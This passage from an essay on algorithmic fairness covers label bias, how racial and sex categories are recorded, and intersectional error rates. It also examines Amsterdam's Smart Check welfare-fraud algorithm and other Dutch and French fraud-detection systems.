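There may never be an unbiased label for crime, but developers can limit the harm by leaving some information out of the model. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that adding information can make a score worse when its label is only a proxy for the true outcome. If two people have the same criminal record but one lives where police patrol heavily, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because a larger share of them would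 have led to an arrest, but is more likely to be arrested again. Including neighbourhood then raises that person's predicted chance of arrest even though their real chance of committing a crime is lower, so the designer should leave it out. The rule is to exclude a variable when, given everything else in the model, it is linked to a higher chance of the proxy but a lower chance of the true outcome, or the reverse. Applying the rule takes some outside knowledge of the true outcome, such as surveys in which people report their own offences.

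## Historical and critical studies of the group categories

Comparisons between groups depend on the records of each person's group as well as on the label, and auditors usually accept those group records without checking them. Historians, sociologists and philosophers have studied how the group categories arise, and many of them hold that measuring social categories helps create them. In their account, officials draw up a list of groups and clerks assign people to them. Schools, employers and courts then rely on those assignments, and the people in a group come to have more in common because others have treated them alike.

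None of this means that race or sex is imaginary. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) stresses that race has real power over people's lives. The paper calls race socially constructed in the sense that history and politics shaped it and could have shaped it differently.

### Who defines the groups and who records them

American racial categories have changed with the government's reasons for counting people. A law of 1790 allowed only a "free white person" to become a naturalised citizen, so courts had to decide who was white. Late nineteenth-century censuses counted "mulattoes", "quadroons" and "octoroons", categories based on supposed fractions of Black ancestry, at a time when eugenics was gaining support. Before 1960, census interviewers decided each person's race. The 1960 census asked people to state their own, which changed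 what the figures measured.

In 1977 the federal Office of Management and Budget set five standard groups for government agencies, and many companies and schools adopted them. A revision in 1997 gave Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders a group of their own, made "Hispanic" an ethnicity instead of a race, and let people report more than one race. A person's category could therefore change between two censuses even if nothing else about them did.

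The racial categories in the COMPAS dispute came from the Broward County sheriff's records, which sorted defendants into Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and Other. Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica reporters, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had assigned people to these groups. Some police forces ask people their race, some copy it from state records and some judge it by sight. One person's recorded race can differ between records in the same jurisdiction, according to Pamela Oliver, a sociologist who studies imprisonment in Wisconsin.

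Sociologists therefore distinguish several things that a "race" column might contain. Hanna and colleagues adapt a list by the sociologist Roth:

| Kind of measure | How researchers usually collect it | What it may suit |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | An open question about how people see themselves | Voting, social networks |
| Self-classification | A box that people tick on a form | Population change, rates of disease |
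| Observed race | An interviewer's judgement | Discrimination, criminal justice |
| Reflected race | Asking what race others take the person to be | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair texture and similar features | Discrimination, health care |

A study of police stops needs data on observed race, because officers react to what they see. Census forms record self-reported race, which can differ from observed race for the same person.

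The way group membership is recorded can change an error rate. Suppose the benefits agency's inspectors record each claimant's group by sight after a visit, and list 60 of the 120 honest people they visited in group B as members of A. The recorded false positive rate in A rises from 40% to 44.4%, and the rate in B falls from 14.3% to 7.7%, although the agency visited the same people. If clerks instead recorded the wrong group at random, the two rates would move closer together. The gap in Broward County could therefore be larger or smaller than the one ProPublica reported, depending on how the county recorded race.

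Contact with an institution can also change how people describe themselves. Hanna and colleagues cite Saperstein and Penner's finding that Americans whose social position improves may "lighten" themselves in later surveys, while those who lose a job or go to prison may "darken" themselves. In that case, race is partly a result of the inequality that researchers use it to explain.

Hanna and colleagues describe race as relational, meaning that it consists in how people and institutions treat one another and is not a natural property of each individual. They object that group fairness metrics treat groups as interchangeable and ignore the hierarchy between them. Equalised odds does treat groups this way, since swapping the names of groups A and B leaves the size of the gap in error rates unchanged. The objection is strong against a designer who defines fairness as equal rates. It matters less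 to an auditor who treats a gap as a warning sign, because the auditor can ask which group the gap disadvantages and how that group has been treated in the past. Hellman already takes this approach, as she is more suspicious of gaps that disadvantage a historically mistreated group.

### Which differences become features

A program can score people only on features, which are facts that somebody decided to record. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue that Dutch welfare offices decided what to record under old assumptions about women and migrants. They combine a history of Dutch welfare with a category analysis, which examines the list of features for the norms behind it.

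Early benefits assumed a male breadwinner and a nuclear family, and officials judged mothers by their moral behaviour. From the 1970s, governments tied benefits more closely to efforts to find work, and often portrayed those who could not comply as cheats. In the same decade, publicly funded researchers studied families from Suriname and the Antilles, then or formerly Dutch territories, and linked Black kinship, single motherhood and reliance on welfare. Later debates about the "failure of multiculturalism" contrasted the hard-working Dutch citizen with the inactive, poorly integrated migrant.

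From about 2018 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam scored welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud, using 315 features. The city put roughly the top 10% forward for investigation. van Schie and colleagues picked out features that concern sex, migration or family life from a list that the city published in 2021:

| Feature | Rank among 315 | Relative importance | Did the city remove it in 2021? |
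|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 100 | No |
| Days under a Dutch language requirement | 11 | 15.2 | Yes |
| Length of current relationship | 14 | 12.4 | No |
| Mother's age at first childbirth | 16 | 11.2 | No |
| Number of children | 17 | 10.9 | No |
| Being a woman | 19 | 9.9 | Yes |
| Number of past unmarried partners | 174 | 0.5 | No |

The city removed sex but kept a mother's age at her first childbirth, which reveals much of the same information. The list also left out obvious candidates, such as how much benefit a person received and whether they met the legal conditions for it. Some features recorded good reasons for not working, including illness, and others recorded a caseworker's opinion of how well someone coped with pressure and setbacks.

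The category analysis uses relative importance, which measures how heavily a model relies on a feature but not whether the feature raises or lowers the score, a limitation the paper does not discuss. The table therefore cannot establish that the model treated young migrant mothers as suspicious. That evidence came from journalists at Lighthouse Reports, who ran the model on realistic test cases. The link to the past is also looser than it may seem, because a welfare office usually needs to know who lives in a household to work out what it is entitled to, and so would have recorded partners and children even if nobody had held the old prejudices. The history makes it plausible that these norms shaped the system, but does not show how much they changed anyone's score.

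The analysis needs only a list of features, so an auditor can do it before an agency scores anyone, whereas error rates usually can't be calculated until there are decisions and outcomes. Van Schie and colleagues recommend it for this reason. They did their own analysis after the journalists had published, so it does not prove that the method predicts harm. A stricter test would have analysts write down which groups they expect a system to disadvantage before anyone runs it.

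Scores then affect the next round of records. Rotterdam's model learned from known cases of fraud, which investigators had found by looking where they already expected it, and they used the model's scores to decide where to look next. Van Schie and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from such data how far the model describes everyone who commits fraud and how far it repeats past suspicion. They also cite Dutch reporting that distrust of the authorities deters people from claiming money they are entitled to. People deterred in this way are missing from the data.

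### The New Jim Code

In *Race after Technology*, Ruha Benjamin (2019), a professor of African American studies at Princeton, describes an automated successor to Jim Crow, the laws and customs that segregated Black Americans until the 1960s. She calls it the "New Jim Code", and defines it in a commentary for *Science* as systems that "hide, speed, and deepen racial discrimination behind a veneer of technical neutrality".

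The book's fifth chapter, *Retooling Solidarity, Reimagining Justice*, lists the forms this takes, which Benjamin calls engineered inequity, default discrimination, coded exposure and technological benevolence. Some designs openly amplify racial hierarchies, many reproduce social divisions by ignoring them, and some make racial bias worse though they are meant to fix it. The term covers both deliberate exclusion and a failed attempt to fix bias, which call for different remedies, so an investigator still has to find out which has occurred.

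Benjamin also proposes treating a glitch as evidence of how a system works rather than as a fluke. A glitch, like a gap in metrics, is evidence of a corrupt system only if sound systems produce it less often.

Benjamin's *Science* commentary, "Assessing risk, automating racism", appeared in October 2019 alongside the audit by Obermeyer and colleagues, which found that a hospital algorithm understated Black patients' needs because it predicted costs. Benjamin praises the audit and then imagines the same tool in 1951, when Henrietta Lacks, a Black mother of five, came to Johns Hopkins Hospital with pain and bleeding. In this scenario, hospitals spend little on Black patients, so the tool predicts low costs for Lacks, the staff send her home and she dies of cancer. The real Lacks was treated in a segregated ward and also died. In Benjamin's version nobody needs to mention race, because the records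 already reflect segregation.

Benjamin writes that "labels matter", and she applies this to the words analysts choose as well as to the outcome an algorithm predicts. Writing that Black patients "cost less" makes the shortfall in spending sound like a fact about the patients, when in her view hospitals and insurers value them less. She responds to the suggestion that patients' distrust plays a part by arguing that the medical industry has not been trustworthy. She makes a similar point about the name "Tuskegee study", which refers only to the place where American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The official name identifies the Public Health Service as the body responsible.

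Describing patients as costing less suggests that a developer need only replace the cost label, while describing them as undervalued by hospitals suggests that hospital spending must also change. The audit's figures fit both descriptions, since a gap in spending between equally ill patients does not show what caused it. Benjamin supports her explanation with historical and sociological work on medicine, and does not try to estimate how much of the gap racism accounts for.

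Benjamin ends by calling for tools that evaluate "the production of risk by institutions" instead of the risk of individuals. The commentary does not discuss error rates, but they treat each overpayment as a fact about a claimant, an assumption that this proposal calls into question. Suppose 120 of the 250 overpayments in group A arose because the benefits agency took months to process changes of income that people had reported on time. Faster processing would cut the base rate in A from 25% to 13%, which no choice of cut-off could do. An auditor who compared only false positive rates would not examine the agency's processing times. Benjamin does not describe how such an evaluation would work, but here it would need only the dates when claimants reported changes and when the agency acted on them.

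LaRock and Batorsky (2021), in *Racism In, Racism Out*, argue that developers could have learned beforehand from historical scholarship that low past healthcare costs did not reliably indicate good health among Black patients. They criticise the proposed repair, a better label, for not addressing the structural causes, and want the option of using no algorithm. The better label removed most of the measured bias without wider reform, so it is hard to see it as a distraction. Their point about foresight is stronger, since the relevant scholarship existed before the algorithm did.

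### Sex and race as separate causes

Long tested whether a false positive rate wrongs anybody by keeping a person's record fixed and changing only their group. Many researchers use a similar comparison to define discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this comparison rests on a mistaken view of what a group is.

Their main example comes from the University of California, Berkeley, where in the 1970s graduate programmes accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. The gap disappeared within departments. It arose because women applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents this with a diagram whose arrows stand for causes. One arrow runs directly from sex to admission, and another path runs through choice of department. Pearl treats the first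 arrow, the "direct effect" of sex, as intentional discrimination. To measure it, an analyst holds the department fixed and changes the applicant's sex.

This works only if the diagram is modular, meaning that one causal link could be changed without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann test this assumption with a religious example. Suppose a diagram has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" and another to "believes the Pope is infallible". Modularity implies that every Catholic could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue while Catholicism stayed the same and kept its other effects. But Mass is part of what Catholicism is, as hydrogen is part of water. Philosophers call this relation constitutive rather than causal.

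They argue that sex is similar. Part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society is that people expect men to do mathematics and that more men apply to study it. They compare this to an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The officer is irrational and perhaps unkind, but earlobes make no difference elsewhere in life, so this is not the kind of discrimination that worries us. It would become that kind if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics. The social pattern makes the act seriously wrong, and the analyst removes that pattern when isolating the direct effect.

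The argument weakens the idea that discrimination consists only of a direct effect. In Rotterdam, an auditor who compared migrants and natives with the same language record would leave out much of what being a migrant involved in that office. But the Berkeley comparison was still informative, because it suggested that investigators should look less at how departments chose among applicants and more at why women applied where they did and why those departments had so few places. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would replace causal diagrams with diagrams of what makes up a category. They accept that a moral theory must still settle which practices are wrong, and they give no procedure for turning their diagrams into a test.

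In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) try to keep race as a cause while accepting that other facts make it up. They describe a bird trained to peck at red things. An object can't be red without being a particular shade, such as crimson, but the bird still pecks because the object is red. They put red and crimson in separate models, one coarse and one detailed, and require modularity only within each. Race could likewise be a coarse summary of ancestry, appearance, names, schooling and much else. In one experiment, employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often than applicants with Black-sounding names and the same CVs. On this account, the experiment can show an effect of race even if names are part of race.

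The solution moves the difficulty to the choice of details. If a man and a woman with identical CVs went to the same job interviews, both wearing skirts and make-up, they would differ only in gender, yet most people would doubt that this is a good test of sex discrimination. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what to vary is partly a moral judgement, and want analysts to state it openly. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) instead uses "backtracking" counterfactuals, which keep the causal laws fixed and work back to what would have had to be different earlier, so it does not need to assume modularity.

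### Groups that cross

The metrics in the earlier sections need no causal diagram, but someone must still choose which groups they compare. In the 1970s, five Black women sued General Motors, which had hired no Black women before 1964 and later laid off its newest workers first. The court would consider race discrimination or sex discrimination but not a combination of the two, and it noted that the company had hired women before 1964. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used the case to introduce the term "intersectionality" for disadvantage that comes from a combination of two categories and cannot be seen by examining either one alone.

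The same thing can happen with error rates. Suppose an agency has 400 honest claimants, 100 in each combination of sex and origin, and visits some of them needlessly:

| | Women | Men | Women and men together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Migrant | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Native and migrant together | 20% | 20% | 20% |

An auditor finds that 20% of women and 20% of men get a needless visit, and that the rate is also 20% for both natives and migrants. But migrant women are three times as likely as native women to get a needless visit, and native men are three times as likely as migrant men.

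Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, proves that scores can satisfy equalised odds or calibration for each trait separately and still fail to satisfy it for combinations of traits. In an example with eight people, the scores are exactly right for Black men and white women and no better than guesses for Black women and white men, yet the error rates match by race and by sex. If equalised odds holds for all the combined groups, it also holds for each trait separately, so checking the combined groups is the safer audit.

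Checking more combinations of group categories does not lead to a system that is fair to every group, because after any mistake a critic can define a group as the people the system was wrong about. Stewart shows that equalised odds can hold for every possible way of dividing people up only if everybody with the same outcome gets the same score, so the score must either sort people perfectly by outcome or be the same for everybody. Allowing small gaps barely helps, because if no two groups may differ by more than 5 points, then no two people with the same outcome may either.

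Real data quickly become too sparse to estimate error rates reliably for every combination of group categories. The Broward County data have six racial categories, two sexes and three age bands, which make 36 groups. If a group has 50 people without the outcome and the system would wrongly flag 20% of such people in the long run, chance alone could easily produce a recorded rate between 9% and 31%. An auditor therefore has to select a few combinations, and cannot make that choice from the data alone.

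Historical work can help auditors choose which groups to compare. Stewart uses the economist Amartya Sen's example of a ruler who persecutes everyone born between nine and ten in the morning. The hour of a person's birth is trivial before the persecution, but afterwards it defines a group that an auditor ought to check. The history of Dutch welfare gives an auditor reason to check single migrant mothers, one of thousands of comparisons that Rotterdam's 315 features would allow. If the auditor then finds equal error rates for them, that would not disprove the historical argument, but this system would give it less support.

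### Detecting discrimination without categories

The hospital algorithm is a strong argument for agencies to keep recording race, even if racial categories are unstable and have a bad history. The algorithm did not use race, and Obermeyer and colleagues could find its bias only because the hospital's own records included race. Without a group column, the benefits agency's false positive rates of 40% and 14.3% would merge into a single rate of 26%, and nobody could tell which group had the higher rate.

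Hanna and colleagues agree that researchers must keep measuring race. They even reject a milder proposal by Benthall and Haynes to have a program find "race-like" groups in patterns of segregation, so that auditors could avoid the official categories. Hanna and colleagues reply that people continue to discriminate by race as they perceive it, that housing patterns may reveal little about courts or schools, and that people would see the new groups as races anyway, as customers of DNA ancestry companies already do with their results.

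Where an agency has no group column, analysts sometimes estimate one, for example from surnames and addresses. The title of *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) makes a distinction that seems sensible for such estimates. Assigning a gender to a particular person makes a claim about that person, but estimating how a system treats women on average need not. The distinction also matters for recorded categories, because officials can use a group column to discriminate. One example from van Schie and colleagues is a fraud register at the Dutch tax administration that included notes on people's "non-western appearance". An agency can reduce this risk by keeping the group data for audits out of the files that its inspectors see.

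Hanna and colleagues advise researchers to explain which categories they used and why, to collect several measures of race where possible, and to ask first whether a comparison by race is needed. A survey of 13 American jurisdictions with predictive policing found that nine had supplied their systems with data from periods when their police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. This is a reason to distrust those systems even before calculating their error rates.

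Collecting several measures would also let an auditor quantify part of the critics' case by repeating the same comparison with each measure and reporting how much the gap changes. Howell and Emerson did something similar when they compared five ways of recording race in American data on social inequality. They found that the pattern of inequality differed with each. Self-identified race in five groups accounted for more of the variation in income, housing and health than the other four measures.

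## Investigations of welfare-fraud algorithms

Comparing groups requires access to a system's decisions, which few outsiders get. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of public systems in use. In European welfare, journalists have done much of this work. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent four years examining fraud-detection algorithms in five countries. Amsterdam's system, Smart Check, is the most useful of these for judging the metrics because the city set out to build a fair algorithm, chose a measure of fairness, corrected the algorithm to meet it and then tried it on real applicants. The fullest account of the numbers is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

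### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam, a caseworker screens welfare applications and passes doubtful ones to investigators. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes, and payments may arrive late as a result. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story Lighthouse reported with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing an algorithm to replace the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

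Smart Check gave each application a score based on 15 data points and flagged those above 0.56 as worth investigating. The data covered an applicant's address and housing, earlier benefits, assets and income, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a national list of government algorithms. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each data point, so that staff could see what had raised a score. One enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it if so, and someone in the income department made the decision.

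Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations of people whom officials had already picked out. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city admitted that its staff had applied the label somewhat subjectively. The model therefore learned from officials' judgements about people whom other officials had suspected.

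### The city's choice of metric

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide for the city's developers, advises them to compare false positives when a system burdens people, as fraud detection does, and gives three ways to do so. For Smart Check, the city chose to divide the number of false positives by everybody in the group:

False positive share = FP / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

For the benefits agency, the false positive share (the proportion of a group's members who are investigated needlessly) is 30% in group A and 12% in group B. The city chose this measure because it reasoned that equal shares would spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It decided against the false discovery rate, the proportion of flags that are mistaken (one minus precision), because it thought that rate measured efficiency rather than the effect on vulnerable groups. The false positive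 share is also practical, because a city can calculate it from its investigations and the size of each group, without knowing what it would have found among the people it did not investigate.

Lighthouse calculated several metrics for the original model. The last row follows from the others.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
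| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Base rate (application deserved investigation) | 47% | 60% |

The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 1.3 times as often as Dutch applicants by the city's measure, and 1.7 times as often by the false positive rate. But the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, with two in five of their flags mistaken, compared with one in three for non-Dutch applicants. The COMPAS dispute followed the same pattern, and unequal base rates explain much of it in both cases.

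The city's measure can be equal for two groups whose false positive rates differ, a weakness that the city's stated reason for using it does not address. A group's false positive share is its false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group with nothing wrong. In these data, 53% of Dutch applicants had nothing wrong, compared with 40% of non-Dutch applicants. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, the same as the Dutch share, the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would still have been 34%, about a third higher than for Dutch applicants. Someone told that a system is equally likely to flag either group wrongly would probably not expect this difference.

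### The first test and the correction

The city first ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before they bring in an algorithm. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction from the algorithm. They wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others.

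The developers then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western nationals whose applications had deserved investigation and less to those whose applications had not. They did the reverse for non-Western nationals. Suppose the data hold 100 investigations of each group, and investigators found a problem in 40 of the Western cases and 60 of the non-Western ones. If each Western case with a problem counts as 1.25 cases and each one without a problem counts as 0.83, and the two weights are swapped for non-Western cases, both groups appear to have a problem rate of 50%. A program trained on these data gains little from facts that merely hint at nationality. The method makes the "we're all equal" assumption, treating the difference between the groups as a flaw in the records whether or not the difference is real.

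As the city had hoped, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share on the test data, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. The gap between men and women remained because the developers had corrected only for nationality. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially. This is expected from the table, since flags on non-Dutch applicants were already more reliable, and flagging fewer people in that group leaves mostly the stronger cases.

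### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 incoming applications, this time with real consequences. (Lighthouse gives the pilot's dates as June to August, and the Algorithm Register gives April to July.) The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction.

| Who was wrongly flagged more often | Caseworkers | First model | After reweighting, test data | Live pilot |
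|---|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| By sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |
| By parenthood | City did not check | Full-time parents | Full-time parents, by more | Applicants with children |

The parenthood row comes from Lighthouse's analysis, which compared false positive rates before and after reweighting. The city told reporters that its own bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

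Smart Check also failed at its main job. It sent more people to investigators instead of fewer, and the applications it flagged were barely more likely to have a problem than those the caseworkers flagged. It is not entirely clear how the city compared the algorithm with the caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the algorithm, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old process, which ruled out a direct comparison on the same applications.

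Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte. The register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the algorithm as out of use but still includes the claim that it "treats different groups more equally than it does now".

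### Why the test results did not hold

Parity in the test data did not carry over to live use. Lighthouse finds the model's decline hard to explain but identifies a cut-off that was too low as one likely cause. The training data contained a much higher share of applications worth investigating than the city normally receives. If half of the training cases deserved investigation but only 7% of live applications did, and the 15 data points were equally informative in both, a score of 0.56 would correspond to only about a 9% chance that a live application deserved investigation.

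Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off, and treats the reversed bias as a separate puzzle, but the two may be connected. The benefits agency's false positive share is 30% in group A and 12% in group B. If the agency lowered its cut-off to 0.1, it would visit everyone, and the share would be 75% in A and 84% in B. The bias would reverse even though the people and their scores were the same, because a very low cut-off wrongly flags more of the group with a larger share of honest people. In Amsterdam that group was the Dutch applicants, at least in the data behind the original model. A low cut-off could therefore explain part of the reversal by nationality, but checking this would require the individual scores from the pilot, which privacy law prevented the city from sharing.

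Staff judgement is another possible cause. The model's mistakes in the pilot followed the same pattern as the caseworkers' mistakes, with more wrong flags for women and Dutch nationals. City employees supplied the training labels and also decided which of the pilot's flags were wrong, so their habits may have influenced both the labels and the pilot's error counts.

Small numbers are another possible explanation, though Lighthouse does not offer it and its written analysis omits the counts needed to test it. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 20% and 24.4%, the chance would be about one in thirty. Lighthouse has published the totals for each group, so other researchers can run this check. Until someone does, unstable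 rates are only a possibility in Amsterdam.

The investigation does support the idea that correcting one group's rate can move another's, since the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened after the city corrected for nationality. But Lighthouse overstates the point when it calls such trade-offs unavoidable and says that, when base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates will invariably increase the gap in false discovery rates or in flagging. The proofs show that the gaps cannot all be zero at once unless prediction is perfect, not that closing one always widens another. If the benefits agency knew exactly who had been overpaid, for example, its gaps in false positive rates and in inspection rates would both shrink, and precision would stay equal. Reweighting adds no new information, so it is much more likely to shift unfairness around, though the mathematics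 did not require parents to do worse.

The city's measure largely avoided the problem of selective labels because, unlike Lighthouse's other metrics, it did not need outcomes for people who were not flagged. Lighthouse counted an unflagged application as correctly left alone if caseworkers also saw no reason to investigate. The outcome for those applicants was therefore a caseworker's opinion, and errors that both the caseworker and the model missed went unrecorded. This makes the pilot's false positive rates less certain than its false positive shares.

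### Rotterdam, France and other systems

Amsterdam's testing was unusual. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to check whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The reporters' 2023 investigation found that the model was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers, among others. Pulitzer Center credits the investigation with forcing the city to suspend the system, but Rotterdam had already stopped using it in 2021. *Gekleurde technologie* ("Coloured Technology"), published that year by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, prompted headlines about a risk of biased outcomes.

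The political aftermath in Rotterdam was mostly about oversight. In a letter to its council, Gemeente Rotterdam (2024) described advice from an algorithm advisory board and an internal evaluation that followed questions from the data protection authority. The audit office then did a second study at the council's request. *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*, an article in the local-government trade publication Gemeente.nu, describes the office's criticism as much milder than in 2021; it was still substantial. *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025), a November report for the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom, cites the office's count of at least 60 highly advanced and possibly risky algorithms in the city.

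CNAF, the French social security agency, also confirmed to Lighthouse that it had never audited its model for bias. By June 2025 campaigners were taking the agency to court, claiming that the model discriminated against people on low incomes and people with disabilities. Without an audit, neither side could cite the agency's own error rates by group.

The best-known Dutch court case concerned SyRI (System Risk Indication), which the national government used to identify possible welfare fraud. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague found it unlawful under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The ruling did not depend on error rates, so it shows that a court can stop a system without first deciding which rates should match. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) cites an article by Wieringa, van Schie and van de Vinne,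 who argue in its title that the discussion should not focus only on privacy.

Other Dutch systems have ended for reasons that the usual metrics do not capture. The municipality of Nissewaard dropped its welfare-fraud detection method. In reply to questions from the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government reported that the research institute TNO had found the supplier's use of the algorithm hard to check. In the childcare benefits scandal, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, with the help of a risk-profiling algorithm, and the cabinet resigned in 2021. Most of those parents were migrants or the children of migrants. A false positive share would have reflected that pattern, but not the debts that followed the accusations.

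### What officials, advisers and recipients still disagreed about

After the Amsterdam pilot, people disagreed about what to compare the results with, but hardly anyone disputed the numbers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not be sure the algorithm did not discriminate, but wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Groot Wassink thought he could not have justified continuing with a biased algorithm. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased, which he called "a bit like no decision."

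Berkers is right that the old process deserves the same scrutiny. Amsterdam has promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times. In a letter, Gemeente Amsterdam also responded to a council motion on how the city prevents bias when it handles benefit applications. The pilot's other results were still reason enough to stop, because an algorithm that investigates more people without finding problems at a higher rate causes more needless investigations, even if it spreads them evenly.

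Hans de Zwart, a former director of Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, had objected before the pilot, warning in a letter that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to women with a migration background, and that fixing this could leave it unfair to such women in certain postal districts. The result for parents was the kind of side effect he feared, though not one he had predicted. He objected more fundamentally to using data about past behaviour to judge what people will do, which no fairness metric could resolve. He suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

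The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of welfare recipients and advocates, had already asked the city in March 2022 to discontinue the project because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council said only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so it considered scoring every applicant disproportionate. Before making the request, it had persuaded the city to use fewer variables and leave out age. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* lists the project as an example of citizen participation and credits the council with "valuable input", but does not mention that the council wanted the experiment to end. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, was not impressed by the argument that caseworkers discriminate too, which she said the council had always maintained.

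People also disagreed about who should have decided whether to use the algorithm. According to Bagchi, Amsterdam's audit office concluded in 2023 that whether to use such an algorithm is a political choice, and that the city's elected leaders were not making it. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member for the Green Party, learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start. The city executive replied to the auditors in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023). It agreed to approve high-risk algorithms itself and to discuss with the council how far it could exclude bias, but called a ban on algorithms undesirable and unnecessary. Amnesty International thinks public bodies should not use AI for such decisions, while Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that audits government systems, would allow it under strict conditions. By March 2025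 Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, was saying that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

### What an outside investigation can see

Lighthouse could examine Smart Check closely because the city handed over the code, the documentation and several versions of the model. European data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the reporters received only totals. These gave them a two-by-two table for each of eight groupings, on three data sets, before and after reweighting. In Rotterdam, reporters ran a model on invented people, which can show which facts raise a score but not how often the model is wrong, because that requires real outcomes.

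The arrangement required Lighthouse to trust the city, which could have invented the numbers, though Lighthouse found no sign that it had. The city also could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although they led to the same conclusions.

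Totals also limit what outsiders can check afterwards. Each of the eight groupings used a single trait, such as sex, citizenship or parenthood, so outsiders cannot use the tables to test de Zwart's warning about women with a migration background. The tables don't show what happened to people after they were flagged, such as how long a payment was late or whether a family fell into debt. A welfare-based audit would need that information.

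Outsiders also have to know that a system exists. Dutch public bodies can choose whether to list their algorithms in the national register. By September 2025 it contained 1,074 algorithms, but none from the city of Breda. Other reporters discovered that Breda had used data dragnets without a legal basis to look for fraud in poor neighbourhoods. When Bagchi asked the ten largest Dutch cities for their impact assessments, eight missed the legal deadline for replying.

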